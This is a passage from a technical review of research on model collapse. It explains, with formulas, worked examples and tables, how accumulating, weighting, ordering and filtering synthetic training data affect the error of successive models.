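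Dey and Donoho compare the accumulated pool with an imaginary pool in which every batch is real. If each batch has n examples, each estimate differs from the true value by an amount on the order of 1/√n. For large n, this makes the two pools so similar that anything very unlikely in the imaginary pool is also very unlikely in the accumulated one. This lets them do their calculations as if all the data were real, then correct for the small shift that each generation introduces. The result is the same rule as in regression, where each generation starts from the previous estimate and adds a new error divided by k.

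For large n, the estimate's variance after k generations is therefore k times the first model's under replacement, but only 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/k² times under accumulation. The same ratios apply to the expected gap between the model's cross-entropy and the best achievable. However long accumulation continues, the estimate is at least as accurate as one fitted to 60 percent of the original real data. In the earlier Gaussian loop, accumulation keeps the fitted variance from falling to zero.

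Dey and Donoho tested logistic regression on four small datasets, three medical ones and one on passengers of the Titanic. Over 50 generations, test loss rose clearly under replacement and barely under accumulation. They then classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10, using features from four pretrained image models, and loss rose in both regimes, though more slowly under accumulation. They had stopped training early to save computation, so the CIFAR-10 experiment does not test the exact bound.

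They argue that the result is relevant to modern networks because the last layer of a language model or image classifier has the required form. However, their proof treats the features that feed this layer as given, whereas a language model trained from scratch learns new features in every generation. The proof also fixes the number of generations first and then lets the batches grow without limit, so it does not cover fixed-size batches over an unlimited number of generations, where the real share of the pool falls towards zero.

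### When accumulation is provably safe

Barzilai and Shamir (2025) address that case in *When Models Don't Collapse*. They start with n real samples, add n samples from the newest model in each generation, and fit every model to the whole pool by maximum likelihood. The models generate complete data points, not only labels as in the regression studies.

Their guarantee depends on several conditions, most of them versions of standard statistical assumptions. The true parameters must lie strictly inside the permitted range, and different parameters must give different distributions. All the distributions in the family must allow the same outcomes. Near the truth, the log-probability of a data point must change smoothly with the parameters. The data must also carry information about every parameter, so that no change of parameters leaves the distribution almost the same.

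Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimate θ_k after k generations and the true parameters θ* satisfies

‖θ_k − θ*‖ ≤ C √(log(4d/δ)/n),

as long as n ≥ c (log k + 1)² log²(7dk/δ). Here d is the number of parameters, and c and C are constants that depend on how well the conditions hold. The right-hand side of the bound does not contain k, so the guaranteed accuracy does not worsen as the generations pass and the real share shrinks towards zero.

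The number of generations affects only how many samples each generation needs, and that requirement grows slowly. With 100 parameters and a 5 percent chance of failure, going from 10 generations to 1,000 raises the required n about elevenfold, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises it about a further fourfold. The proof does not give a value for c, so a developer cannot use it to calculate how many samples would be enough in practice.

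Barzilai and Shamir also ran simulations with normal, exponential and beta distributions, using 20 to 100 samples per generation. Over as many as 100 generations, the average error stayed close to that of the first model.

### A collapse with all the data kept

Barzilai and Shamir also show that the guarantee needs conditions of this kind. They construct a model family that learns well from real data, approaching the truth as the sample grows, but still collapses in the second generation when synthetic data accumulates.

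In their construction, the real data consists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has two parameters, a and m, and generates numbers from the mixture

½ U[0, 1] + ((1 − a)/2) U[0, 1 − 2a] + (a/4) U[2, 3] + (a/4) U[m, m + f(a)],

where U[x, y] spreads probability evenly from x to y. The parameter a runs from 0 to 1/4, and a = 0 reproduces the real distribution exactly. The last component is a spike somewhere between 2 and 3, and its width is f(a). For a up to 1/10, the width is 1/39. Above 1/10 it shrinks to 1/(32 × 128^(2n) − 1), which is almost nothing.

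Suppose n is 1,000. The largest of the real numbers will typically be about 0.999. The likelihood is higher for a model that puts a little extra probability on the range that contains the data, so maximum likelihood typically sets 1 − 2a equal to that largest number. This makes a about 0.0005. The first model is excellent, since its total variation distance from the truth (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event) is also about 0.0005.

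Because a is no longer exactly zero, however, each number the first model generates has a probability of a/2, or about 1 in 4,000, of falling between 2 and 3. The proof guarantees that at least one of the 1,000 synthetic numbers does so in about 4 percent of runs, and a direct calculation gives roughly 20 percent. These probabilities do not shrink as n grows.

Suppose one of the synthetic numbers is 2.7. The second model trains on all 2,000 numbers, and maximum likelihood picks the parameters that maximize the product of the numbers' probability densities. If a is at most 1/10, no number has a density above 17/16, so the product cannot exceed (17/16)^2000. If a is 1/8 and the spike covers 2.7, the density at 2.7 is 128^2000. Every other number has a density of at least 1/32, so the product is at least about 4^2000. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses an a above 1/10 because of a single number.

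The second model's distance from the truth is now above 0.1, at least 200 times the first model's. It places more than 5 percent of its output between 2 and 3, where real data never falls. This happens even though all 1,000 real data points are still in the training set and make up half of it. Increasing n improves the first model but doesn't prevent the second model's error.

This family must be designed for a particular sample size, but Barzilai and Shamir's second construction uses a single family for every sample size n. Its models can spread into one new interval after another until a sample lands where a very narrow spike fits best. The total variation distance then reaches at least 3/8. Larger samples delay this collapse, but the family can be chosen so that the delay grows as slowly as log log n.

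Both constructions are artificial, as Barzilai and Shamir say. They attribute the failure mainly to a lack of smoothness, because a tiny change in the parameters can transform the model. The first construction also breaks two other conditions, since the true value of *a* lies on the edge of its range and the real distribution gives zero probability to numbers that nearby distributions can produce. Language models avoid the last problem because they give every token some probability.

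A milder experiment with a one-parameter beta distribution suggests that smoothness also matters in ordinary families of distributions. Over 100 generations, the error grew by a factor of 1.25 when the parameter's true value was 1, and by a factor of 3.27 in a less smooth case where it was 0.1.

Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately, but they do not prove it. Large networks have many parameter settings that produce the same model, so some of the conditions do not hold without adjustment. The theorem shows that accumulation can be safe as the share of real data approaches zero, but does not establish this for any particular language model.

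### The cost of treating all data equally

These studies weight all accumulated examples equally, regardless of when they arrived. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether equal weighting is a good way to use the accumulated data. In its setting, a share α of each new batch is synthetic and the rest is real, and the learner cannot tell which examples are which. When α = 1, data accumulates without fresh real data.

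They first estimate the mean of a distribution by averaging the whole pool. If v is the variance of one batch's average, the variance V_k of the estimate in generation k follows

V_k = ((k − 1 + α)/k)² V_{k−1} + v/k².

With α = 1, the first factor is one and the variance again levels off at 1.645v. With α = 0, the variance falls to v/k, as it would with ordinary real data. It approaches zero for any α below 1, but slowly once more than half of each batch is synthetic, when it shrinks roughly as k^(−2(1−α)). If 90 percent of each batch is synthetic, halving the variance takes about 32 times as many generations, compared with twice as many for purely real data.

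Amin and colleagues prove that giving extra weight to the first batch beats equal weighting whenever the synthetic share α is above some threshold below 1. With α = 1, using only the first batch keeps the variance at v, well below 1.645v. This weighting requires knowing which batch came first, but not which later examples are synthetic.

Equal weighting can do lasting harm in classification. Amin and colleagues study a learner that always picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the pool. Their example has three possible inputs, one of which is rare, with a probability of 1/n. For large n, the first n real examples omit this input about 37 percent of the time. The first classifier may then label it incorrectly, because the training data did not include its label.

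Whenever the rare input appears later, its label comes from the current classifier with probability α and is the true label otherwise. The learner follows the majority of the labels it has seen. If α is above one half, wrong labels arrive faster than correct ones, and the probability that the correct ones never catch up is 2α − 1, which is one half when three quarters of the labels are synthetic.

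The expected error therefore never falls below (2α − 1)/(8n), even though new true labels keep arriving forever. This bound is small because the input is rare. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.75, it is about 0.00006. Still, the result shows that a large and growing supply of real data does not by itself correct an early mistake about something rare.

Amin and colleagues propose two other learning methods that can correct such mistakes for any α below 1. The first occasionally deploys a classifier that labels at random. The synthetic labels from those rounds are pure noise and don't repeat the learner's mistakes, so the learner can eventually infer the true labels. The second method compares each new label with the previous classifier's prediction. If they differ, the label must be real, and the learner can use these cases to find where the classifier is wrong. The second method's error falls roughly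 in proportion to 1/√k, compared with k^(−1/4) for the first.

The guarantees for both methods do not account for the computation required. The second method also requires knowing α and having access to the exact model that produced the synthetic labels. Developers who train on web text usually have neither.

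## The case that any constant share of synthetic data limits learning

Developers add training data because they expect error to keep falling. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that if synthetic data makes up a constant share of the training set, however small, then beyond some size a larger set no longer gives a better model. They call this strong model collapse. Error has to level off above what real data alone would eventually reach, but it does not have to grow over the generations.

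### One training run with two sources of labels

A single model trains once, not over repeated generations, on n examples with d features each. All the inputs come from the same distribution. A share 1 − p of the examples have labels from the true weights w₁ plus noise, and the remaining share p have labels from slightly wrong weights w₂ plus noise. The model treats all examples alike, and the test measures its error against the true weights. The squared gap, c², is the average squared difference, before noise, between the labels the two sets of weights give the same input.

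The simplest case has independent features with variance 1, so that c² = ‖w₂ − w₁‖². With unlimited data the noise averages out, and least squares picks the weights w that minimise

(1 − p)‖w − w₁‖² + p‖w − w₂‖².

The minimum is at w = (1 − p)w₁ + pw₂, which lies a fraction p of the way from the true weights to the wrong ones. The remaining error is therefore

‖w − w₁‖² = p²c².

More data cannot lower this floor, because it leaves the proportions unchanged. Halving the synthetic share cuts the floor to a quarter.

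With finite data, the model also has an estimation error of about σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. If there are 100 features, the noise variance and squared gap are both 1, and 1 percent of the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.01², or 0.0001. The estimation error falls to that level at about one million examples. Before then, the synthetic data makes little difference.

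| Examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0103 | 0.0210 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 10 million | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.0100 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.0100 |

### When the number of features grows too

This derivation is the textbook limit, in which the number of features stays fixed while the examples increase. Dohmatob and colleagues let both grow together at a fixed ratio φ = d/n, which is closer to the practice of enlarging models along with their data. When there are more examples than features, they find

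E ≈ σ²φ/(1 − φ) + p²c² + p(1 − p)c²φ/(1 − φ).

The first term is the usual estimation error and the second is the floor. The third appears because the learner cannot distinguish real from synthetic examples, so the random mix of true and wrong labels acts like extra label noise. With 200 examples in the 1 percent case, the third term is about 0.01, a hundred times the floor. It vanishes as the number of examples grows relative to the number of features, but the floor remains.

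With more features than examples, the paper's general theorem gives an extra error close to pc²/φ when φ is large. The paper's separate formula for this case omits a factor, so its result is too high. By the theorem, the extra error is then proportional to the synthetic share instead of its square. A 1 percent share with ten times as many features as examples adds about 0.001 to the error.

To study model size, the researchers used a simplified neural network that randomly projects the inputs onto m features and trains only the final layer. If the synthetic labels are poor, enlarging the model tends to increase the harm as long as m is below the number of examples. Error spikes when m equals the number of examples. Beyond that point, enlarging the model reduces the harm but does not remove it. In simulations with 500 examples, the largest models performed best with a small amount of good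 synthetic data, medium-sized models performed best with poor synthetic data, and very small models were never the best.

### Tests on digits and children's stories

Dohmatob and colleagues trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits, with another network supplying the synthetic labels. The synthetic share ranged from 0.1 to 90 percent. At higher shares, error fell more slowly as data was added and eventually levelled off. The effect faded only as the share approached zero.

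They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million simple stories written by a larger language model, so the "real" data is again model output. A GPT-2 model trained on these stories generated the synthetic versions from the same prompts. Moderate shares of synthetic data delayed the fall in loss, but the runs did not show a plateau. The researchers say they expect one eventually, or at least much slower improvement.

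The abstract gives "1 per 1000" as an example of a share that can cause collapse. An earlier version, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), gave 1 percent. In the theory, any positive p produces a floor, so there is no smallest harmful share. In the regression example, however, a share of 0.1 percent gives a floor of one millionth, which matches the estimation error only at 100 million examples. The language-model runs included that share, but the delay the researchers claim is for moderate amounts.

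A further test compared GPT-2 models with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters, all trained only on synthetic stories. The larger models had lower loss when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, and the smaller ones did better above 30 billion. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Judging by the length of the stories, the synthetic set held roughly 4 to 11 billion tokens, so the longest runs repeated it several times. The larger models may have overfitted more as a result, and the test had no matching runs on real data to rule this out.

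### Missing tails and changed scaling laws

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already studied how synthetic data changes scaling laws, which describe how error falls as a power of the amount of data. Schaeffer and colleagues count a changed scaling law as a separate definition of collapse. The simplest model in *A Tale of Tails* is a learner that memorises the answer to every item it has seen and fails on all others. An item might be a fact or a skill, and the i-th most common one appears with probability proportional to i^(−β). The error is the total probability of the unseen items, which after T examples is roughly T^(−(1−1/β)). With β = 1.5 this is T^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

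Now suppose a generator produces only the k most common items. The learner never sees the rest, and its error becomes roughly

E ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

Ignoring constant factors, with k = 1,000 and β = 1.5 the error levels off near 0.03 after about 32,000 examples. Top-k or top-p sampling can cut the tail this way. A limited training set can too, because the T₀ examples used to train a generator include only about the T₀^(1/β) most common items.

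A low temperature thins the tail without cutting it off, so learning slows but the error does not level off. A temperature of 0.5 doubles β in the synthetic data to 3. The error on real data then falls as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data instead of eight times as much.

In this memorising model, even a small constant share of real data restores the original scaling law. If 2 percent of the examples are real, the plateau lasts until about 1.6 million examples. After that the error falls at its old rate, though the learner needs about 50 times as much total data as it would with only real data. Targeted real data can also fill the gap, but only if it starts almost exactly where the synthetic data stops. If it covers only much rarer items, the items in between stay unlearned.

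This result differs from the later paper's because the synthetic data differs. In the memorising model, the synthetic data is incomplete but always correct, so real examples fill in what is missing. In the regression model, some of the labels are wrong, and the learner averages them with the right ones. Ordinary text is closer to the regression model, because several words can follow the same passage and a learner has to estimate their frequencies. *A Tale of Tails* accordingly limits its claim of full recovery to tasks with a single right answer, such as arithmetic.

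The researchers also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on Wikipedia passages whose endings earlier models had rewritten. The first synthetic dataset was still useful, but the second was much less so. Mixing 2 percent of the original data into every generation greatly reduced the damage.

### Does the gap stay open?

Barzilai and Shamir object that *Strong Model Collapse* describes a different situation from accumulation. That paper's synthetic labels come from a bad source whose quality does not change as the dataset grows. A generator trained on T₀ real examples would have a squared gap of about σ²d/T₀, which shrinks as T₀ increases.

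The results of Amin and colleagues support this objection. When every batch includes fresh real data, their estimate of a mean approaches the true value at any constant synthetic share below 1, because the generator also improves. A constant synthetic share therefore limits how far the error can fall only if the gap between the synthetic and real data never closes.

When synthetic data accumulates and no fresh real data is added, the error in the regression proof stays bounded but never falls below the first model's. Training this way therefore avoids diverging error but still meets the standard for strong collapse.

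The floor can also be very small. By the same reasoning as for the accumulated pool of stories, if a language model perfectly learns a mixture with 1 percent synthetic documents, its log loss on each real document is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, higher than if it had perfectly learned the distribution of real documents. For a 500-token document, that is about 0.00002 per token. Actual models do not learn the mixture perfectly, and limited data or capacity can make the harm larger.

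### Can weighting or relabelling remove the floor?

If developers know which examples are synthetic, they can give them less weight. With a total weight of α on the synthetic data, the same derivation gives a floor of α²c². As the amount of real data grows, the best α approaches zero, so Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that reweighting amounts to discarding the synthetic data.

Repeatedly replacing the synthetic labels with the newest model's predictions removes the floor if the supply of real data grows at least as fast as the synthetic data. In the paper's simulations, however, training on the real half alone gave better results.

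These conclusions concern very large datasets. When real data is scarce, synthetic data can help despite the floor. Suppose the regression example has a smaller squared gap of 0.01, and a developer adds as many synthetic examples as there are real ones. This cuts the error from 0.11 to about 0.055 with 1,000 real examples, but raises it from 0.001 to 0.003 with 100,000. The synthetic data stops helping at around 20,000 real examples.

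### Training on synthetic data first

The order of the data also matters. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example or small batch. They compare training on a random mixture with a two-stage method that uses all the synthetic data before the real data. Both methods pass through the data once.

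With the mixture, wrong labels keep pulling the weights away from their true values, so the error levels off at a floor proportional to p²c², as in the least-squares analysis. In the two-stage method, the synthetic data determines only where the second stage starts. Real examples then gradually remove the starting error, so the floor disappears for the same constant p.

A case with a single weight shows when the first stage helps. Let θ be the true weight, θ + δ the synthetic source's weight, w₀ the starting weight, M the number of synthetic examples and σ₂² their noise variance. With the step sizes that Li and Zou chose, two-stage training beats training on the same real data alone exactly when

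δ² + σ₂²/M < (w₀ − θ)².

The left side is the expected squared error after the synthetic stage, and the right side is the squared error of the original start. If θ is 1, w₀ is 0, the noise variance is 1 and the synthetic source's weight is 1.9, six synthetic examples are enough to lower the expected error. If the source's weight is 2 or more, no amount of synthetic data helps. Further training on real data shrinks any benefit or harm, since it reduces both starting errors at the same rate.

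Li and Zou tested mixed and two-stage training on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using a language model with 16.1 million parameters. The synthetic share was 30, 60 or 90 percent. Mixed training stayed worse than training on real text alone, while two-stage training came closer to it as the budget grew. Under mixed training with 90 percent synthetic text, larger models lost more at small and intermediate budgets. Because runs were compared at the same total budget, those with synthetic text had less real text, which accounts for some of the gap.

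Another experiment held the amount of real text constant and first trained models on about 25 to 200 million tokens of synthetic text from DistilGPT-2, a small existing language model. At a sampling temperature of 0.9, the synthetic stage consistently lowered the loss on real text, and more synthetic text helped more. At 1.5, the gains were smaller and appeared only with larger amounts of synthetic text. At 4.0, with much shorter prompts and no cut-off on unlikely tokens, the synthetic stage did harm that later training on real text did not undo. The models with a synthetic stage trained for longer than those without one, so the experiment does not show whether repeating the real text would have helped as much.

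## The case that selecting synthetic data decides the outcome

In most of the training loops described so far, everything a model generates goes into the next training set. Developers who make synthetic data on purpose usually filter it, discarding answers that fail a test or keeping the ones that people prefer. A fourth group of researchers argues that this filtering matters more than whether developers keep the old data.

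In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of selection. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each round started from the previous round's model but used only newly generated solutions, which replaced the old ones. When the researchers trained on every solution, accuracy on test problems fell from 21.9 to 15.3 percent. When they kept only correct solutions, accuracy rose to 37.1 percent, about the same as after one round of training on human-written solutions (36.9 percent).

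The loop with filtering still used some real data. The researchers checked the solutions against the original dataset's correct answers to all 7,000 training problems. Those answers brought the same real information into every round, even though the training set contained no human-written solutions.

### Why choosing can add information

Without selection, a model has nothing to learn from its own output. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show this with a short calculation. If a model p_θ trains on exact samples y from its own distribution, the average direction in which training pushes its parameters is

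Σ p_θ(y) ∇ log p_θ(y) = ∇ Σ p_θ(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. Individual samples still push the model about at random, which is the sampling error behind the Gaussian results. A verifier upsets this balance by removing samples for reasons that the model's own probabilities do not reflect.

This helps only if the verifier can recognise good answers that the model seldom ranks first. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested this on a problem with exact answers. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 percent of the true values.

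When the transformer chose the most probable token at each step, it was right 20.2 percent of the time. Beam search then produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was right for 60.4 percent of the matrices, but the candidate that the model rated most probable was right for only 19.2 percent. A verifier that could pick out the right candidates would therefore produce a training set with about three times as many correct answers. The other 40 percent of matrices had no correct candidate to select.

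### How good the verifier has to be

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose a share p of the synthetic labels is wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The selected data then contains right and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. The right ones are in the majority as long as p is below

p* = φ/(φ + ψ).

Feng and colleagues proved that p* is the threshold for a simple two-class classifier trained on unlimited synthetic data. The classifier agrees with the best possible one on every example below p* and gives the opposite answer on every example above it.

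For example, suppose 60 percent of labels are wrong. If nobody checks them, φ and ψ are both 1, so the threshold is 50 percent and training fails. A verifier that keeps 90 percent of the right labels and 30 percent of the wrong ones raises the threshold to 75 percent. Two-thirds of the selected labels are then right, and training succeeds.

Unlike the regression model in *Strong Model Collapse*, this classifier follows the majority of the labels, so a minority of wrong labels causes no permanent error. However, the sudden jump at p* depends on ideal conditions. In simulations with limited data, only data selected by a perfect verifier matched real data for training. With a weaker verifier, about 10,000 selected examples gave a better model than larger sets, plausibly because the model starts to learn the verifier's mistakes when it has more data.

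Feng and colleagues also trained new transformers on up to 10 million generated eigenvalue answers. Without a verifier to filter the answers, the new models were worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much training data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Selection began to help at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about 54 percent of the wrong ones. In theory, this point should equal the generator's error rate, which was about 80 percent, so the match is only rough.

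### Answers that the model never produces

Filtering can make a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. Amin and colleagues saw this when they repeated their experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. After five rounds of filtering, the model solved 62.6 percent of the training problems on a single try, up from 22.7 percent. But the share it solved at least once in 32 tries barely changed, from 69.8 to 69.0 percent.

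To reach the remaining problems, they proposed adding a little outside help. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. The current model writes k answers to every prompt, and a checker keeps a right one where there is one.
2. Prompts without a right answer go to an outside source, such as a person. The source only has to answer a share β of them correctly, and does not have to know which.
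3. The kept answers and all the outside answers, right or wrong, join the accumulated data, and the model trains on everything. Each round's outside answers have a fixed total weight α.

Amin and colleagues proved that after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the model answers a random prompt from the set correctly at least 1 − ε of the time, provided that

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1 and k ≥ (2 ln T + ln N)/β,

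where N is the number of prompts. Suppose the outside source is right one time in ten, the target error is 1 percent and α is 0.01. Then 74 rounds are enough. With 7,000 prompts, the model would have to write 175 answers to each prompt in every round.

The algorithm works because the outside source concentrates on what the model still gets wrong. The set of failed prompts shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − β per round, so the fixed weight α is spread over fewer prompts each time. When the source gets a hard prompt right, that answer outweighs the earlier wrong ones. The model then repeats it with probability at least β, and k tries will almost certainly produce it again for the checker to keep. The researchers compare this to boosting, an older method that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones by focusing each on its predecessors' mistakes.

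The guarantee assumes that the checker never errs and that the model reproduces the answer frequencies in its training data exactly, even for the rarest answers. It covers only the prompts in the training set, but the experiments give some idea of what happens on new problems. In these experiments, the outside source was the original Gemma model, which made extra attempts at the problems the current model had failed. The table shows accuracy on test problems, in percent.

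| Training data | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human-written answers, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| All of the model's own answers, five rounds | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Only its correct answers, five rounds | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Correct answers plus outside help on failed problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| Correct answers plus outside help on random problems | 42.0 | 33.4 |

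In both mathematics and code, the largest difference is between checking and not checking. Outside help clearly improved the mathematics results, but most of that gain remained when the help went to random problems. The help made little difference to the code test results, possibly because there were only 374 training problems.

### Selection by human preference

Most text and pictures have no right answer, so developers and users often select what they like. A person might generate several pictures and post only the best one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed the effect of repeatedly training models on outputs selected this way in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

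In their model, every possible output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. A person looks at K candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^r(x), and the next model trains on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r(x) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^r(x) / Σ p_t(y) e^r(y).

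The average reward rises, but over many rounds only the highest-scoring outputs survive. Suppose 5 percent of a model's output is in an unusual style that scores one point below everything else. Each round divides the odds of that style by e (about 2.72), so its share falls to 1.9 percent after one round, 0.71 percent after two and 0.26 percent after three. Selection is weaker with only two candidates to choose from, and 0.84 percent remains after three rounds.

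Mixing in real data limits this narrowing. If a share m of every training set is real, the next model's distribution is

p_{t+1} = m p_real + (1 − m) p_selected,

so no kind of content can fall below m times its original share. In the example, if half of each training set is real, the unusual style levels off at about 3.1 percent. If a tenth is real, it levels off at about 0.75 percent, which is still well above the zero it would otherwise approach. The real data has to come from the original distribution, however. Human-written text that people have already selected for popularity would have the same bias.

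Checking for correctness, by contrast, leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged. Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers are wrong and in the usual style, 55 percent are right and in the usual style, and 5 percent are right and in an unusual style. People prefer the usual style by one point but cannot spot the errors. If every model learns its training data perfectly and sampling error is negligible, the shares after three rounds are as follows.

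| Data | Wrong | Right, usual style | Right, unusual style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Checked for correctness | 0% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Selected by preference | 42.0% | 57.7% | 0.26% |

Here preference selection removes almost all the variety but none of the errors. It would work better if people noticed mistakes and marked them down, so the result depends on what the reward measures. The correctness check could also reduce variety if it rejected right answers in an unfamiliar format.

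### Selection against a narrow reference

Even a verifier meant to protect quality can cause collapse if it has access to too little real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that cannot pool their records, such as hospitals and banks. A hospital that compares synthetic records with those of its own patients may reject accurate records of conditions it rarely treats.

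They proved that, for Gaussian data, accumulation does not prevent collapse under this kind of selection. Each generation keeps the generated samples closest to a local target and adds them to a pool that still contains the original data. The pool's mean moves to the target and its variance falls to zero. Its distance from the original distribution stays finite, so degradation is bounded by that measure, but the tails are lost completely.

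A case in one dimension shows why the old data does not prevent this. Suppose the local target is the true mean, and each generation keeps the quarter of samples closest to it. The variance of that central quarter is only about 3 percent of the full variance. Batch k makes up 1/k of the pool, so, ignoring sampling error, it multiplies the pool's variance by

1 − 0.97/k.

The variance falls to about 11 percent of its original value by generation 10 and to about 1 percent by generation 100. This narrowing is a systematic error, so it does not average out as batches accumulate. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance falls at least as fast as a power of the number of generations.

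They also tested selection on diffusion models trained on small photographs. Ten parties held different real images as references, and most parties' images had a skewed mix of classes. In each round, the researchers kept a quarter of the generated images, added them to a pool and trained on a random subsample. The table shows the FID (lower is better) after ten rounds. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain animals and vehicles, and CelebA contains faces.

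| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to cluster centres (K-means) | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Closest to the average real image (CenterMatch) | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the spread of real images (CovMatch) | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Combined references, faster version | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| Combined references, slower version | 71 | 65 | 69 |

Two of the three existing methods did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. All three beat it on faces. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the structure that faces share, which lets even a skewed reference capture their basic features. When each party's references had the same mix as the full dataset, the existing methods reduced the damage. The researchers' own methods, which combine information from all ten parties without sharing the raw images, did best on every dataset. The pool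 contained no real images, so the experiment does not show how far real data would have offset the bias.

A related problem arises if the reference comes from earlier models. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied programs that choose which variables a model may use. They tested these programs on 4,088 gene-expression measurements from each of 71 samples. When each generation's labels came from the previous model, the genes they chose differed more and more from those chosen with real labels. Even a final model trained on real labels then performed worse, because it could no longer use the discarded genes.

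### The model's own confidence as a filter

Selection takes fewer resources when it uses the model's own probabilities. Sumit and colleagues cite a proof by Fu and colleagues (2025) that keeping the answers a model is most confident about prevents collapse under certain conditions. When Sumit and colleagues tried a simple version on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, it made overconfidence worse. The model's confidence and accuracy roughly matched at the start, but after five rounds of training on the more confident half of its answers, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. With training on a random half, confidence ended 0.3 points below accuracy. This was a single run, and Fu and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the fixed original model scores several candidates per prompt.

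Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, do the reverse and ignore the words that a model is already confident about. Parker's (2026) news report on the work, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes it as a study from the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* and says the method lets models tolerate over 2.3 times the proportion of synthetic data.

The truncated cross-entropy method changes how a model learns and leaves the training documents as they are. If the model already gives the correct next token a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9, the method leaves that token out of the training loss. The idea is that models are unusually confident about text they generated, so skipping these tokens weakens the feedback loop and leaves more weight on rarer content. The rule applies to real text too, so developers do not need to know which documents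 are synthetic.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama and Gemma with about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, the newest model rewrote the entire previous training set, and the researchers added a new batch of real text. They then asked the model to choose between true and false statements about the first batch, which had gone through the most rewrites. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and they counted a score below 75 percent as failure. The Llama model failed between the first and second generations with ordinary training, and after three generations with the new method.

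The 2.3 figure therefore describes how long one model lasted before it failed, not the proportion of synthetic data it could tolerate. The researchers give a smaller figure, over 1.7, in their conclusion. Their general benchmarks also offer little evidence that the method slows collapse. On the Wikipedia data, the Llama model trained with the method scored 1.9 points higher on average before any synthetic data was added, and 1.7 points higher after five rounds. Factual recall is better evidence, because the advantage there grew from 0.8 to 2.2 points.

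Sumit and colleagues tested the same method in their Qwen loop. It kept the model's confidence within about 2 points of its accuracy, compared with almost 5 points of overconfidence under ordinary training. But accuracy was about 57 percent either way, so this experiment can't show whether the method can prevent a loss of accuracy.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

Selection is most reliable in mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with a known result or run a program against tests. These checks do not depend on the probabilities earlier models assigned, so they need not drift over the generations. They can still miss errors, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass its tests but fail on other inputs.

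Another experiment by Feng and colleagues shows that open-ended text is harder to check. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. To simulate an ideal verifier, they kept the eighth of the generated summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A model trained on this selection did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. However, the selection required a professional summary of every article, so it saved no human work.

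Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that did not need those summaries. Llama 3, a newer model, wrote better summaries than the generator but was barely better than random selection at choosing training data. The generator chose better than Llama 3 when it selected the summaries it found most probable, and a model trained on that selection outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that this selection favoured articles that were easy to learn from, including many that the generator had not trained on. The new information came from those real articles. In the eigenvalue experiment, the model could only choose among its own answers to the same question, and selecting by its confidence did not help.

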